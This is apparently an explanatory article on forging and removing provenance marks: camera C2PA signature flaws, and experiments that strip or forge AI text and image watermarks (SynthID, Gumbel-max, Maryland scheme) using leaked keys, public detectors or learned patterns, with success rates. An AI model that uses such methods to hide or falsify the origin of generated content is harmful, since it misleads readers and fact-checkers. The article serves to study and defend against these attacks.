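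The phone's security chip kept the keys secret, but Buchanan didn't need them, because the chip signed what the phone's software sent it.

Buchanan says he informed the relevant parties at least 90 days before he published. He had posted a video on YouTube, which Google owns, and YouTube had labelled it "captured with a camera" because of its false credentials. The label disappeared on the day he published, presumably because someone at Google removed it by hand, and Buchanan linked to another video instead. Removing the label did not change the video's signature, which other verifiers would still accept.

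YouTube's help page warns that the label can be wrong. According to a passage quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion of Buchanan's report, someone could film a screen showing synthetic content, and camera manufacturers will keep developing ways to detect this. One participant complained that the page mentions none of the other known limitations.

In October, Buchanan (2026) reported in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* that a signed file's apparent date could mislead viewers even though the time-stamping service had worked as intended.

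That second finding may matter more for recovery than the first. If a verifier relied on a misleading date when applying C2PA's revocation rules, it could accept a forgery made after the revocation as an older photograph, even though nobody had stolen the time-stamping service's key. That would depend on how each tool links the date to the picture. Buchanan is very sceptical of the Pixel 10's built-in clock but did not test it.

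### What guarding the key leaves open

Only the two oldest cases here involved a copied key. Neither Horshack nor Buchanan extracted the keys, and in the October case the relevant signing service was sound. Better key storage would have prevented ElcomSoft's attacks, but it would not have stopped the camera from signing the pug image.

Key protection still limits the damage. A copied key works on any computer, and its owner can't get it back. Someone who misuses a camera has to keep that camera working and, in Nikon's design, away from the company's cloud. Google can in principle stop certifying phones it knows are vulnerable. Buchanan considers this a weak defence, however, because some weaknesses are in the hardware of phones already sold, and updates mostly can't fix those. A forger also doesn't need to own a vulnerable phone if someone who has one is willing to sign pictures for strangers,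 a risk raised in the Hacker News discussion.

Unlike a key theft, a design flaw of this kind is present from the moment the product ships, so a revocation has to cover every genuine photograph signed since then. Nikon's service was optional and had run for only nine days, so revoking everything did limited damage. The Pixel 10's camera app attaches credentials to every photo it takes, so the same remedy would cancel the credentials of every photo that owners had taken with it since buying the phone. Google's privacy protections make it very difficult to revoke only the pictures from misused phones.

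A verifier can't tell from the file whether a forger copied the key or tricked the camera. To conclude that the camera photographed the scene, the verifier has to trust all the hardware and software that handled the picture before it was signed.

Manufacturers are trying to reduce how much of that has to be trusted. Apple's signing at the sensor should rule out the kind of substitution that worked on the Z6III. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses photographs of screens, which even a perfectly secure sensor would sign. Sony says its 3D verification can confirm that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject rather than an image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images.

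According to the heise column, photographs of screens are less of a problem than critics suggest, because full provenance also records who took a picture, when and where. A picture of the US president at the White House is convincing if it comes from a well-known agency photographer, and much less so from an unknown person in a village. This is a fair point about press photography, where a picture's credibility depends heavily on the photographer's name. It doesn't help with a Pixel photo, whose credentials deliberately leave out the owner's identity.

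Nikon has been working with the news agency Agence France-Presse since at least January 2024 on a watermark built into the firmware of future cameras. It is supposed to show a picture's origin even after someone has stripped the metadata. But if the camera also applied the watermark to a picture built from an unauthenticated file, the forgery would have a false watermark as well as a false signature, and the watermark would be harder to remove.

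All of these cases became public because the people who found the flaws wanted to publish them. The cases show what was possible, but not how often anyone has used a camera's signature to deceive. They also depend on which equipment researchers could get. When asked whether cameras from Sony, Leica or Olympus were any better than phones, one participant in the Hacker News discussion expected them to be no harder to break but said they were outside the budget. The lack of published attacks on those cameras is not much evidence that they are secure, though the participant's guess is no evidence that they are insecure.

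## Experiments with exposed watermark keys and detectors

Researchers who attack cameras are limited to the ones they can afford, but watermark researchers can build the whole system themselves. They mark text with their own key, give a simulated attacker some or all of the secret, and count how often the attack works. They can then repeat the attack without the secret to measure how much the leak helped, which a real breach doesn't allow.

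The October 2026 study by Milis and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Maryland, makes the most direct comparison. The team says nobody had systematically measured how much a public detector would help an attacker.

### Attacks with and without the secret

Milis and colleagues had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 1,000 open-ended questions posted on Reddit. The watermarked answers averaged about 360 tokens. In the removal tests, the attacker tried to keep the detector from flagging these answers. In the forgery tests, the attacker started from 1,000 human-written answers, averaging 220 tokens, and tried to make the detector report them as the model's. The detector's threshold allowed one false positive in a thousand.

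The attacker either had a smaller AI model rephrase the whole text or changed about 10% of the words. The attacker's access to the detector ranged from none, to a yes/no answer, to a score for every word with every key published.

The tests covered Gumbel-max and another well-known design, which the team calls the Maryland scheme. At each step, the Maryland scheme uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model is made more likely to choose green tokens, and the detector counts them. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should include about 50 green ones. A count of 80 would be strong evidence of a watermark, because chance produces that many in only about two of every million texts.

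The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the single-key version of each scheme.

| Scheme and attack | No access | Yes/no answer | Word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max, removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Gumbel-max, forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max, forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
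| Maryland, removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Maryland, removal by word edits | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Maryland, forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Maryland, forgery by word edits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Rephrasing usually removed the mark even when the attacker knew nothing, so exposing the key could raise the success rate by at most about 30 percentage points for Gumbel-max and 10 for Maryland. The 70.4% blind success rate for Gumbel-max may understate how easy blind removal is, because the result depends on which model does the rephrasing. On a two-key version of Gumbel-max, blind rephrasing succeeded on 82.0% of texts when the rephrasing model came from the same family as the model that wrote them. Two models from other families succeeded on 98.5% and 99.1%, but they changed the text more.

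Without access, forgery succeeded between 0.0% and 0.4% of the time, which is close to the false positive rate expected at this threshold. With access to word scores, small edits forged the Gumbel-max mark on 56.3% of the human answers, and rephrasing forged the Maryland mark on 78.6%. An attacker who has the secret therefore mainly gains the ability to put the mark on someone else's writing.

The secret also makes it possible to remove the mark with fewer edits. Changing a tenth of the words blindly removed the Gumbel-max mark from only 1.5% of texts, but the same amount of editing guided by word scores removed it from 72.2%. The key would therefore help a lot if someone wanted to keep an answer almost word for word, but little if a paraphrase were acceptable.

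Word edits forged Gumbel-max much more often than Maryland, while rephrasing forged Maryland more often. A rough calculation suggests why word edits did so badly against Maryland. In a human answer of 220 tokens, about 55 should be green by chance, and the detector needs about 76 to report a watermark. Changing 22 tokens can add at most about 22 to the count, so nearly every change would have to turn a non-green token green. Gumbel-max doesn't cap the score of a single token. Unmarked text of that length scores 220 on average and needs about 269 to be reported, but one high-scoring token can add 3 points or more, so 22 changes are often enough.

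Forgery can also succeed more often than 56.3% of the time. With an exposed Gumbel-max key, the success rate rose to 99.3% when the attacker could change 20% of the words, but was only 7.8% when the limit was 5%. A rephrasing attack that used the scores more directly passed 95.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the version in the table. The two-key detector recognised 98.3% of the model's own unaltered answers, so the best forgeries passed about as reliably as real output.

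Adding a second key gave little protection when the attacker could see both. Forgery of Gumbel-max by word edits fell only from 56.3% to 48.3%, and removal by word edits rose from 72.2% to 97.8%.

### How a published detector differs from a stolen key

A detector that returns a score for every word gives an attacker much of what a stolen key would. A detector that reveals less is a weaker substitute for the key. With only a yes/no answer, forgery never succeeded more than 1.1% of the time, because the attacker can confirm that a forgery works but can't tell how to improve one that doesn't. A yes/no answer helps more with removal, since the attacker can stop as soon as the detector no longer finds the mark. This raised the success of rephrasing against Gumbel-max by 11 points and left the texts slightly closer to the originals.

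Milis and colleagues find that a detector that returns a single probability for the whole text leaks nearly as much as one that returns word scores. The probability shifts when the text changes, so an attacker can estimate what each word contributes, though this takes at least twice as many queries. A company that opens its detector to the public would give up a good deal of protection by answering "99.7% likely" instead of "yes".

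A public detector differs from a stolen key mainly in how much control the company keeps. The company can limit queries to its detector, log them, or shut the service down. A thief with the key can test unlimited texts on their own computer, and the company may not find out until forgeries appear. Shutting down a detector stops attackers from learning more from it, but they keep what they have already learned.

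The thief can also watermark new text as a model generates it, instead of altering existing text. The success rates for word scores are therefore better read as a minimum for what a stolen key makes possible.

### Other models, shorter texts and more careful attackers

Milis and colleagues repeated some tests with two other open models, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2. Blind rephrasing removed the watermark from over 90% of these models' texts. Forgery by word edits succeeded at about the same rate for all three models' watermarks. With one of two keys exposed, 20.1% to 22.9% of the edited texts passed a detector that used both.

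In the team's tests across 17 languages, changing a fifth of the words forged the exposed key's mark on 87.6% of texts on average, with rates ranging from 37.5% in Hindi to 100% in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. No language had more than 72 texts, so the figures for individual languages are rough.

Text length makes a larger difference, even without an attack. The two-key detector found the mark in 98.3% of full Qwen answers, but in only 57.7% when it used just the first 100 tokens of each. It found only 6.4% for Gemma 3 at the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's wording is, and 96.3% for SmolLM2, which varies its wording more. A forger who wants to mark one defamatory sentence faces the same difficulty. The forgery experiments on ordinary prose described here all used texts averaging about 200 tokens or more, so they don't show that anyone could forge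 a mark on something as short as a typical social media post.

Testing a defence only against an attack that doesn't adapt to it can also make the defence look better than it is. In one set of tests, Milis and colleagues gave the provider a second key that the attacker couldn't see and a check that flagged text with a much stronger watermark under one key than the other. Forgeries that changed up to a fifth of the words got past both safeguards 18.8% of the time. When the attacker knew about the check and limited the attack to avoid triggering it, as many as 44.7% got through.

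### Learning the pattern from marked text alone

An attacker with neither a key nor a detector can still look for patterns in a marked model's output. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, were the first to automate this and test it under realistic conditions. They knew the watermarking scheme's design but not its key. They collected 30,000 responses from a marked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, and used them to estimate which words the watermark favoured in which contexts.

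The main target was SelfHash, a variant of the Maryland scheme that earlier researchers had considered safe. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens, and the detector's false positive rate was again one in a thousand. When the attacker used Mistral-7B, over 80% of the forgeries were well written and flagged as watermarked. With a smaller model of 2 billion parameters, the share was between 55% and 87%, depending on the task and the model under attack. The forgeries included harmful texts that one of the imitated models always refused to write, so a company could have been blamed for text its model would not produce.

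The stolen pattern also made the watermark easier to remove. On marked texts of more than 1,000 tokens, a standard paraphrasing tool alone removed the SelfHash mark at most 3% of the time, but with the stolen pattern it succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Blind rephrasing usually worked in the October 2026 study, but the answers there were about a third as long, and a watermark is more likely to survive in longer text. Learning the pattern could still make removal much easier for a long report or a book chapter.

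Jovanović and colleagues knew of no text watermark in commercial use at the time, so they were warning about a future risk. Three companies now use one, and later researchers have studied what makes a watermark pattern hard to learn.

The number of preceding tokens that determine each score strongly affects how hard a watermark is to forge. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are a trillion possible three-token contexts, while 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens contain at most 24 million tokens. Most contexts therefore never appear, and few appear often enough to reveal a preference. SelfHash uses three preceding tokens, but a single token determines the outcome each time, so an attacker has far fewer cases to learn. A variant that combines all three was harder to forge, with success rates of 54% to 77%.

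Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, found a sharper drop in forgery success when the watermark depended on the previous four tokens instead of three. They gave the attacker 10,000 marked texts and measured how often the detector ranked a forgery above a random unmarked text, where 50% is chance. For the Maryland scheme, the figure was between 86% and 91% when the watermark depended on the previous one, two or three tokens, and 61% when it depended on four.

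Milis and colleagues tried the 2024 method on their two-key Gumbel-max scheme and found an even steeper drop in forgery as context grew. With two tokens of context, the method forged the watermark on most texts. With three, it never succeeded on more than 3% of them.

A longer context makes the watermark harder to forge but easier to remove by paraphrasing. In the 2024 tests, the paraphrasing tool alone removed the harder-to-forge variant's mark from between 71% and 92% of long texts. If most people who want to remove a mark can do so by rephrasing anyway, it seems reasonable to accept a mark that is easier to remove in return for protection against forgery.

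The 2026 results also suggest that at least one commercially important watermark design is harder to forge than to remove. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a research toolkit's version of SynthID-Text, not Google's own system. After the removal attack, the detector ranked marked texts above unmarked ones no more than 55% of the time, so removal was close to complete. But at a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted only 4% to 13% of the forgeries. The same method forged the Maryland watermark on 36% to 48% of texts. The forged texts were in English and 200 tokens long, and the team acknowledges that its method considerably damages their quality.

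### Forging with only a hundred examples

Most schemes that companies use are "distortion-free", meaning that, like Gumbel-max, they don't change the model's word choices on average. That should make them harder to imitate, and until recently, results with large training sets supported this. In one comparison, a model trained on 10,000 examples forged a distortion-free scheme called PF-Watermark only 6.0% of the time. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement of that approach, which succeeded 3.5% of the time against PF-Watermark but 56.0% against a variant of the Maryland scheme.

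The comparison comes from *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), whose own method succeeded 62.0% of the time on PF-Watermark. A forgery counted only if it kept the original meaning. The attacker had a small 4-billion-parameter model and only 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and a marked rewrite of it, with no access to the key or the detector. The same model succeeded between 36.3% and 58.0% of the time on the other five schemes. All the texts were 500 tokens long.

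If that result holds up, limiting how much text a customer can generate won't prevent forgery, since anyone could collect 100 examples in ordinary use. But 62% may not be typical. The success rate on PF-Watermark was 20.8% with 50 pairs and 25.3% with 200, so the method did best at the size the team chose for its main experiments. An attacker model with 8 billion parameters reached only 29.8% in the same setup, and did about as well as the smaller one only after the team changed part of the training.

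The model also passed the PF-Watermark detector 47% of the time after training on text with a different scheme's mark. When it was trained on PF-Watermark text and tested on that other scheme, the pass rate was 0.25%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overlaps between the schemes' weaknesses. It is hard to see how a model could learn one scheme's secret pattern from another scheme's text, so some of the forgeries may have succeeded because of a quirk in the detector or the test set-up.

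A more ambitious attack tries to recover the key itself, which would let an outsider do anything a key thief could. In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) estimated the key sequence of a distortion-free scheme closely enough that forgeries needed about 20 symbols to pass, the same as text made with the real key. When they corrupted 5% of the samples, the forgeries needed more than 45 symbols.

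The demonstration was small, however. Its "text" used only two symbols instead of a full vocabulary, the model had 125 million parameters, and the detector allowed a 5% false positive rate. The calculation also used the model's probabilities at each step, which commercial chatbot users usually do not have. The result shows that a distortion-free design does not by itself hide the key, but it gives little indication of how long a production key would stay secret.

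None of these experiments attacked a commercial text watermark in use. OpenAI released textGrain days before Milis and colleagues published, too late for them to include it. Researchers who build their own target know the design and can choose the context length, while a real attacker might have to guess both. But a real attacker could collect far more than 30,000 responses from a popular service.

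### What one marked image can reveal

Cao and colleagues distinguish between an image watermark's robustness, meaning that it survives changes to the image, and its security, meaning that outsiders can't forge it. A watermark can have one without the other, and work published in May 2026 suggests that making a watermark more robust can make it less secure.

In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied services that hide each customer's secret string of bits in all of that customer's pictures to show who owns them. A decoder checks a picture by reading the hidden bits and comparing them with the customer's string.

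Part of the secret can be read from the marked pictures themselves. The watermark is the small difference between the marked picture and the original, and an attacker can estimate it without the original. In tests on a system called StegaStamp, the estimate from a single picture kept enough of the message for the decoder to read much of it in a forgery. Using several pictures from the same customer made the forgeries look better. The attacker did not need the secret string or the decoder.

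An attacker who could also use the embedding service as an ordinary customer could work out the string itself with fewer than two requests per bit, or under 200 requests for a 100-bit message.

These estimated differences also had a recognisable pattern for each customer, so sorting them by similarity grouped pictures from the same customer together. Publishing pictures under two names could therefore reveal that both names belonged to one person, even if nobody decoded the message. Zhang, Dong and colleagues use the term "identity leakage" for this weakness, forgery and extraction of the secret string.

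Robustness training made the leakage worse. Developers make a watermark durable by adding noise, compression and other damage during training, so that the encoder puts more of the message into the picture and the decoder can recover it from faint traces. This also makes the message easier to recover from an estimate of the watermark. Forgeries of robust versions decoded more accurately than forgeries of the ordinary version, and pictures from the same customer formed tighter groups.

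The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The correlation between how much two secret strings differed and how much the resulting watermarks differed was already 0.95 for ordinary training, and rose only to 0.96 and 0.97 for the two robust versions. The average distance within a group changed more, falling from about 1.04 to 0.62 in one case. But these distances come from a technique for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and distances in one such drawing are not reliably comparable with those in another. The improvement in decoding is better evidence because it measures what a forger would want.

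Giving every picture a different message would stop people from linking a customer's pictures, but Zhang, Dong and colleagues say it would not prevent forgery or extraction and would require the service to store the originals. They instead train the encoder so that the message can be read from the marked picture but not from the difference between that picture and the original. They report that this greatly reduces the attacks' success without making the watermark less durable.

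If an AI company put the same mark on every customer's images, linking pictures would matter less, because the mark would show only which company's model made them. Forgery would matter more, because every published image would be another sample of the same secret, and one successful estimate of that secret could be enough to put the company's mark on a genuine photograph.

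## Watermark detectors in public use

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported the theft or leak of a watermark key from a commercial service, although a theft could go unnoticed until somebody disputed a flagged picture. Google published the code for its text watermark in October 2024, but the code doesn't reveal the key Google uses with it.

Outsiders have little evidence about commercial watermarks beyond the results of the companies' own detectors. Most of the public evidence concerns Google's SynthID. PPC Land points out that checking an image requires sending it to the company that made the watermark.

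Text is harder still to check, because Google's public detector accepts only images, video and audio. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small game in the EU asks whether the text he buys from Google is watermarked. He could not find a definite statement, and EU law requires him to mark the text himself if Google doesn't. If paying customers can't tell whether their text has a watermark, outsiders have little chance of noticing a forged one.

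### The April 2026 dispute over SynthID

Developer Alosh Denny's analysis of SynthID's image watermark is the closest thing to a public leak so far. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (The Verge, April 2026) reports Denny's claim that about 200 images from Gemini were enough to recover the watermark's pattern. Denny said he could then weaken the mark in Google's images or insert it into other pictures. PPC Land reports a figure of roughly 123,000 images, so the two articles may describe different stages of the project.

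Google spokesperson Myriam Khan disputed the claim, telling The Verge it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". PPC Land later wrote that Google had not published a response, but it seems to have missed Khan's statement.

Much of the argument came from conflating three achievements: finding a pattern in the images, defeating Google's detector, and obtaining the key. Finding a pattern is the most plausible. One encoder marks the output of all Google's image models, so the marked images probably have something in common, and researchers have used a similar method to recover part of the secret behind other image watermarks. But the decoder may also rely on signals outside the shared pattern.

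It is much less clear whether Denny could defeat the real detector. He admitted that he never managed to delete the mark and could at best "confuse the decoder enough that it gives up". That might be enough for someone who wants to hide where an AI image came from. Google's denial doesn't rule this out, since a tool that can't remove the mark systematically may still work on some images.

Neither article gives a success rate for removing the watermark or for forging it. PPC Land quotes a 91% drop in "phase coherence", which appears to measure how much was left of the pattern that Denny himself had identified. It also gives an image quality of 43 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of about two brightness levels out of 255, which nobody would see. Neither number is the share of altered pictures that Google's detector failed to recognise. Measuring that share on a few hundred ordinary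 pictures would have settled much of the dispute.

Denny said he had no inside access and did not claim to have obtained a key. For a learned watermark like this one, the nearest equivalent to a key is the trained encoder, and someone who copied it could make marks as good as Google's own. Marks made from only an estimate of the pattern are imperfect, and Google may be able to retrain its decoder to reject them while still accepting genuine ones.

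No independent test of Denny's results appears to have been published. Weatherbed concluded, without trying the tool, that SynthID had not been reverse-engineered to the point where an unskilled person could download something to add or remove the mark. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) appeared in July, and a French article with the same headline, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, emphasizes the mark's resistance to editing and compression. Resistance to such everyday damage is useful, but it is weak evidence that the mark can withstand an attacker who has studied the pattern. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) warns newsrooms that internet users have created tools that purportedly remove SynthID marks.

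### Verdicts that fact-checkers have published

SynthID has helped to expose several fakes. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found the mark in a viral picture that seemed to show US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark was still readable even though people had been sharing screenshots. In September, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used SynthID to check a picture of the home secretary in a keffiyeh. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that the watermark showed the picture was made with OpenAI's tools.

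These successes don't show how often the detector misses a mark. A fact-checker who gets a negative result can't tell whether the detector failed or the picture never had a mark, and is unlikely to write about it.

Contradictory verdicts are easier to notice. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Google's Gemini chatbot to check a picture the White House had posted. Gemini first said that the picture contained markers of Google's AI tools. In the third test, it said that Google's AI had not made the picture.

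Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a likely reason for some contradictions like these while checking a video for Lead Stories. When he gave Gemini several files in one chat, it tended to repeat its first result for the later files, which produced both false positives and false negatives. Google said in July that it had fixed this. The fault seems to have been in the chatbot that relayed the results, and the watermark and its detector may have been working properly. Nobody has shown that the same fault explains The Intercept's results. People had used the check in Gemini 50 million times by May 2026, so many of them may have received a wrong answer that had nothing to do with the watermark.

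Berg (2026) made a more serious complaint to Google's vulnerability programme in February. He said the detector flagged genuine photographs as Google AI after he edited the camera's raw files with masks in Adobe Lightroom Classic, a standard program for professionals. If he is right, a carefully edited news photograph is more likely to be flagged than a casual snapshot. This is one person's account, but Google itself warns of false positives and false negatives in its documentation for business customers, quoted in Mentat's *SynthID's truce*, and calls the result a probabilistic estimate.

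### Five politicians' pictures

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. Until then, only journalists and other early testers could use the dedicated tool, and the public had to ask Gemini. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

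The update suggests that Google found something to correct, but it doesn't prove that all five verdicts were wrong. Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real". The update could be a retrained decoder, a higher score requirement for reporting a mark, or a change in how the tool words its answers.

Five errors would not be surprising even if the detector worked as designed. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detector handles over a million requests a day across Google's services. DeepMind tested the partner version of SynthID at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false positives, and politicians' photographs get checked more than most. Calculating an error rate from the five cases would require knowing how many genuine pictures the detector passed.

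### Telling an error from an edit or a forgery

When a detector flags a photograph whose owner denies using AI, the detector may be wrong, someone may have edited the photograph with AI without disclosing it, or the watermark may be forged. The denial rules out very little, because a politician may not know what an aide did to a picture, and the aide may not think of a phone's retouching button as AI. Google has told Full Fact that the watermark can't show whether AI created a whole image or only modified one, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

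Small edits cause confusion even without a watermark. In May 2026, people questioned whether a photograph shared by John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, was AI-generated. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* explains that the photograph showed a real event but had been "edited quickly" by the party to lighten a billboard.

Forgery looks like the least likely explanation for the five October pictures. A forger would have had to add the false mark to the file before the politician posted it. Marking a copy and circulating it would be far easier, but anyone could expose that by checking the politician's own post. There is no public evidence of forgery in these cases.

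An outsider could learn more if the owner supplied the original file from the camera. The table gives the results one would expect.

| Check | Detector error | AI edit | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the original through the detector | May be flagged too | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Repeat the owner's stated edits, without AI | May produce the same flag | No flag | No flag |
| Compare the original with the flagged version | Only the stated edits | Often a visible change in content | Faint changes, same content |
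| See which part of the picture is flagged | May match nothing in particular | May match the edited area | Wherever the forger put it |

The last check is now possible because, according to Voss, the detector can show which regions of a partly edited image carry the mark. If it flagged only the billboard in a picture like Swinney's, an AI edit would be the obvious suspicion.

These checks are not conclusive. An AI tool that only sharpens or denoises a photograph leaves its content unchanged, so the result could look just like a forgery. Detector errors may also depend on compression the website applied after upload, in which case the tester would have to repeat that step too. The checks also rely on the owner to say honestly which file is the original, unless the camera signed it.

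Google's decoder produces a score and a hidden message, which are better evidence than what Google shows the public. DeepMind kept the two separate so that the detector could still recognise a picture whose message was too damaged to read. A forger who imitated only the general pattern might therefore get a picture flagged without producing a readable message, whereas a recent, lightly compressed AI edit should contain one. An unreadable message would not prove forgery, because ordinary damage can also make a message unreadable. If Google told fact-checkers the score and whether the message was readable, they could investigate disputed verdicts much better, but a forger could use the same details to improve the next attempt.

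### How far one leak could spread

Google counted 10 billion items marked with SynthID in May 2025 and 20 billion when it announced image checking in the Gemini app, according to its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. By May 2026, the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. These are Google's own figures, and no outsider can audit them.

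Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and released its own verification tool the same week. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* states that the public detector recognises files from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's. The voice company ElevenLabs has also adopted SynthID.

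The damage from a leak would depend on whether these companies share a secret, and none appears to have said publicly whether they do. Google has a separate version of SynthID for partners, so a leak at OpenAI might leave the mark on Google's own images intact. The hidden message in the partner version is easily long enough to give each company its own identifier. Full Fact's check of the home secretary's picture confirms that the detector can tell OpenAI's marks from Google's.

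Two different arrangements would produce the same verdict, so it doesn't settle the question. If the partners all use one encoder and change only the message, a thief who copied it from any of them could probably write any partner's message, and nobody could trust a mark that named OpenAI, NVIDIA or Kakao. If Google trains a separate encoder for each partner, one leak would affect one company. The risk also depends on whether partners send their images to Google to be marked or run the encoder themselves, which would give a thief several places to steal it from.

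A leak of the image encoder should not affect any company's text watermark, because those work differently and have their own keys.

The companies share a detector, whether or not they share encoders, so a thief who copied its decoder could practise attacks on every partner's watermark. Ordinary public access is much less dangerous. In experiments by Milis and colleagues, yes/no answers barely helped forgers. A map of the marked regions reveals more than a yes/no answer, though results for text may not apply to images. Google can limit and log requests, but it could easily overlook a patient attacker's few thousand among a million a day.

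According to PPC Land, YouTube automatically labels videos as AI-made if it finds a SynthID mark or suitable Content Credentials, and the uploader can't change the label. If forged marks appeared on genuine videos, the owners would have to persuade YouTube that the detector was wrong.

The EU's Code of Practice will push companies further towards shared detection. Its signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and Google has cited its SynthID partnerships as its way of complying. Companies can do this safely if each runs its own detector and answers the others' queries. Giving each other the detectors would be riskier, especially for text, because they would also be sharing the watermark key.

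## Replacing a leaked watermark key

A company that learns its text watermark key has leaked can switch its models to a new key. This is called key rotation, and it works well for anything the models write afterwards. The thief can't add the new mark, and the detector tests for each key separately, so it can report which key's mark it found.

Text the models generated before the key was replaced still carries the old mark, and the company can't change the mark in people's essays and emails. It can detect that text only if it keeps the old key. Even then, a match no longer proves that its model wrote the text, because anyone with the leaked key can produce the same match.

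A key leak does less damage to time-stamped signatures than to watermarks. When a thief copied the news agency's signing key on 1 March, its February photographs could still be authenticated because their time-stamps showed that the signatures existed before the theft. A watermark normally contains no date. Anthropic says that Claude's carries no identifying information, and a detector computes its score from only the words and the key. A text that Claude wrote in February and a forgery from July could therefore get identical scores, even if everyone agreed on when the key leaked.

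Outside evidence can sometimes date a text. If a web archive saved an essay in February, nobody could have forged its watermark with a key that leaked in March. The subject matter can also reveal a forgery, since a model that stopped using a key in June can't have used it to write about an event in September. But most private text has no archived copy, and a careful forger would avoid recent events.

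Changing keys on a schedule, before any leak, reduces how much text one leak can put in doubt. With a new key every month, a stolen key would affect only one month of output, unless the thief also got the archive of old keys. Scheduled changes are less useful against people who learn the watermark's pattern from marked text. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows how many samples a company can safely release under one key. The 2024 stealing experiments needed only $42 worth of responses, so a monthly change would hardly stop anyone from collecting enough text.

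### What it costs to keep old keys

Each key that a company keeps gives its detector another chance to flag unmarked text by mistake. Suppose the company has ten independent keys and tests each at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The probability that an unmarked text passes all ten tests is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, so the detector wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts, about ten times the rate for a single key.

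To bring the total false positive rate back to 0.1% with ten keys, the company has to test each key at about 0.01%. Long texts can usually meet the stricter threshold. For a Gumbel-max watermark on 220 tokens, the score needed to report a watermark rises from about 269 with one key to 280 with ten and 289 with a hundred. Watermarks in short texts are more likely to be missed, because many of these texts barely reach the threshold for one key.

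For text, the extra computing takes only microseconds per key, according to Aremu and colleagues. It takes longer for an image watermark such as Tree-Ring, whose detector has to run the image generator in reverse.

False positives also add up across companies' detectors. Android Authority quotes Anthropic's explanation that a different AI's watermark would have a different key, and perhaps a different method. Someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text therefore has to consult several detectors, each with its own retired keys.

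This assumes that each key has the advertised false-positive rate. If one of the ten keys wrongly flagged 2% of texts instead of 0.1%, the combined rate would be nearly 3%.

### Checking the replacement

When Dao and colleagues tested random keys, a detector with an advertised false positive rate of 1% could wrongly flag more than 40% of some kinds of content. Two faults contributed to these results, and a new key can affect only one of them.

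The first fault is that some keys wrongly flag more human writing than others. An average false-positive rate of 1% could mean that nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The measured differences were smaller, but on the kind of text where each scheme did worst, between 4.5% and 17.1% of keys, depending on the scheme, had false-positive rates above 1.5%. The lowest figure was for textGrain, which the team had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report because the detector isn't public. A company that replaces a good key with a random one therefore has a small risk of getting a worse one.

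The second fault affects every key. Some detectors have no formula for predicting the scores of unmarked text, so their developers run them on a sample of it and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. The main SynthID-Text detector works this way. Dao and colleagues calibrated it on 10,000 web passages, and it then wrongly flagged 1.1% of fresh web text. On Python code, it wrongly flagged 34% on average, and more than 1.5% with each of the 1,000 keys. On average, it also flagged about 20% of European Parliament proceedings and 11% of emails from the energy company Enron, but only 0.4% of Wikipedia text. Google hasn't confirmed that it uses this version of the detector. If it does, a new key would not fix the problem with code.

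Calibration also goes out of date. The team calibrated keys on web text from one year and tested them on text from later years, using data from 2013 to 2025. For several schemes, the share of bad keys grew as the gap between the years widened, and SynthID-Text's calibrated detector deteriorated fastest. A company may still be testing new writing against retired keys a decade after it last used them, so it would have to recalibrate those keys from time to time.

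How much testing a new key needs depends on the scheme. With watermarks that look back only one token, the same keys tend to be bad on many kinds of text, so a test on ordinary web pages is a good guide to how a key will perform elsewhere. With textGrain, which looks back four tokens, a key's results on one kind of text are almost no help in predicting its results on another, so the company would have to test code, emails and legal documents separately.

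### A threshold that suits almost any key

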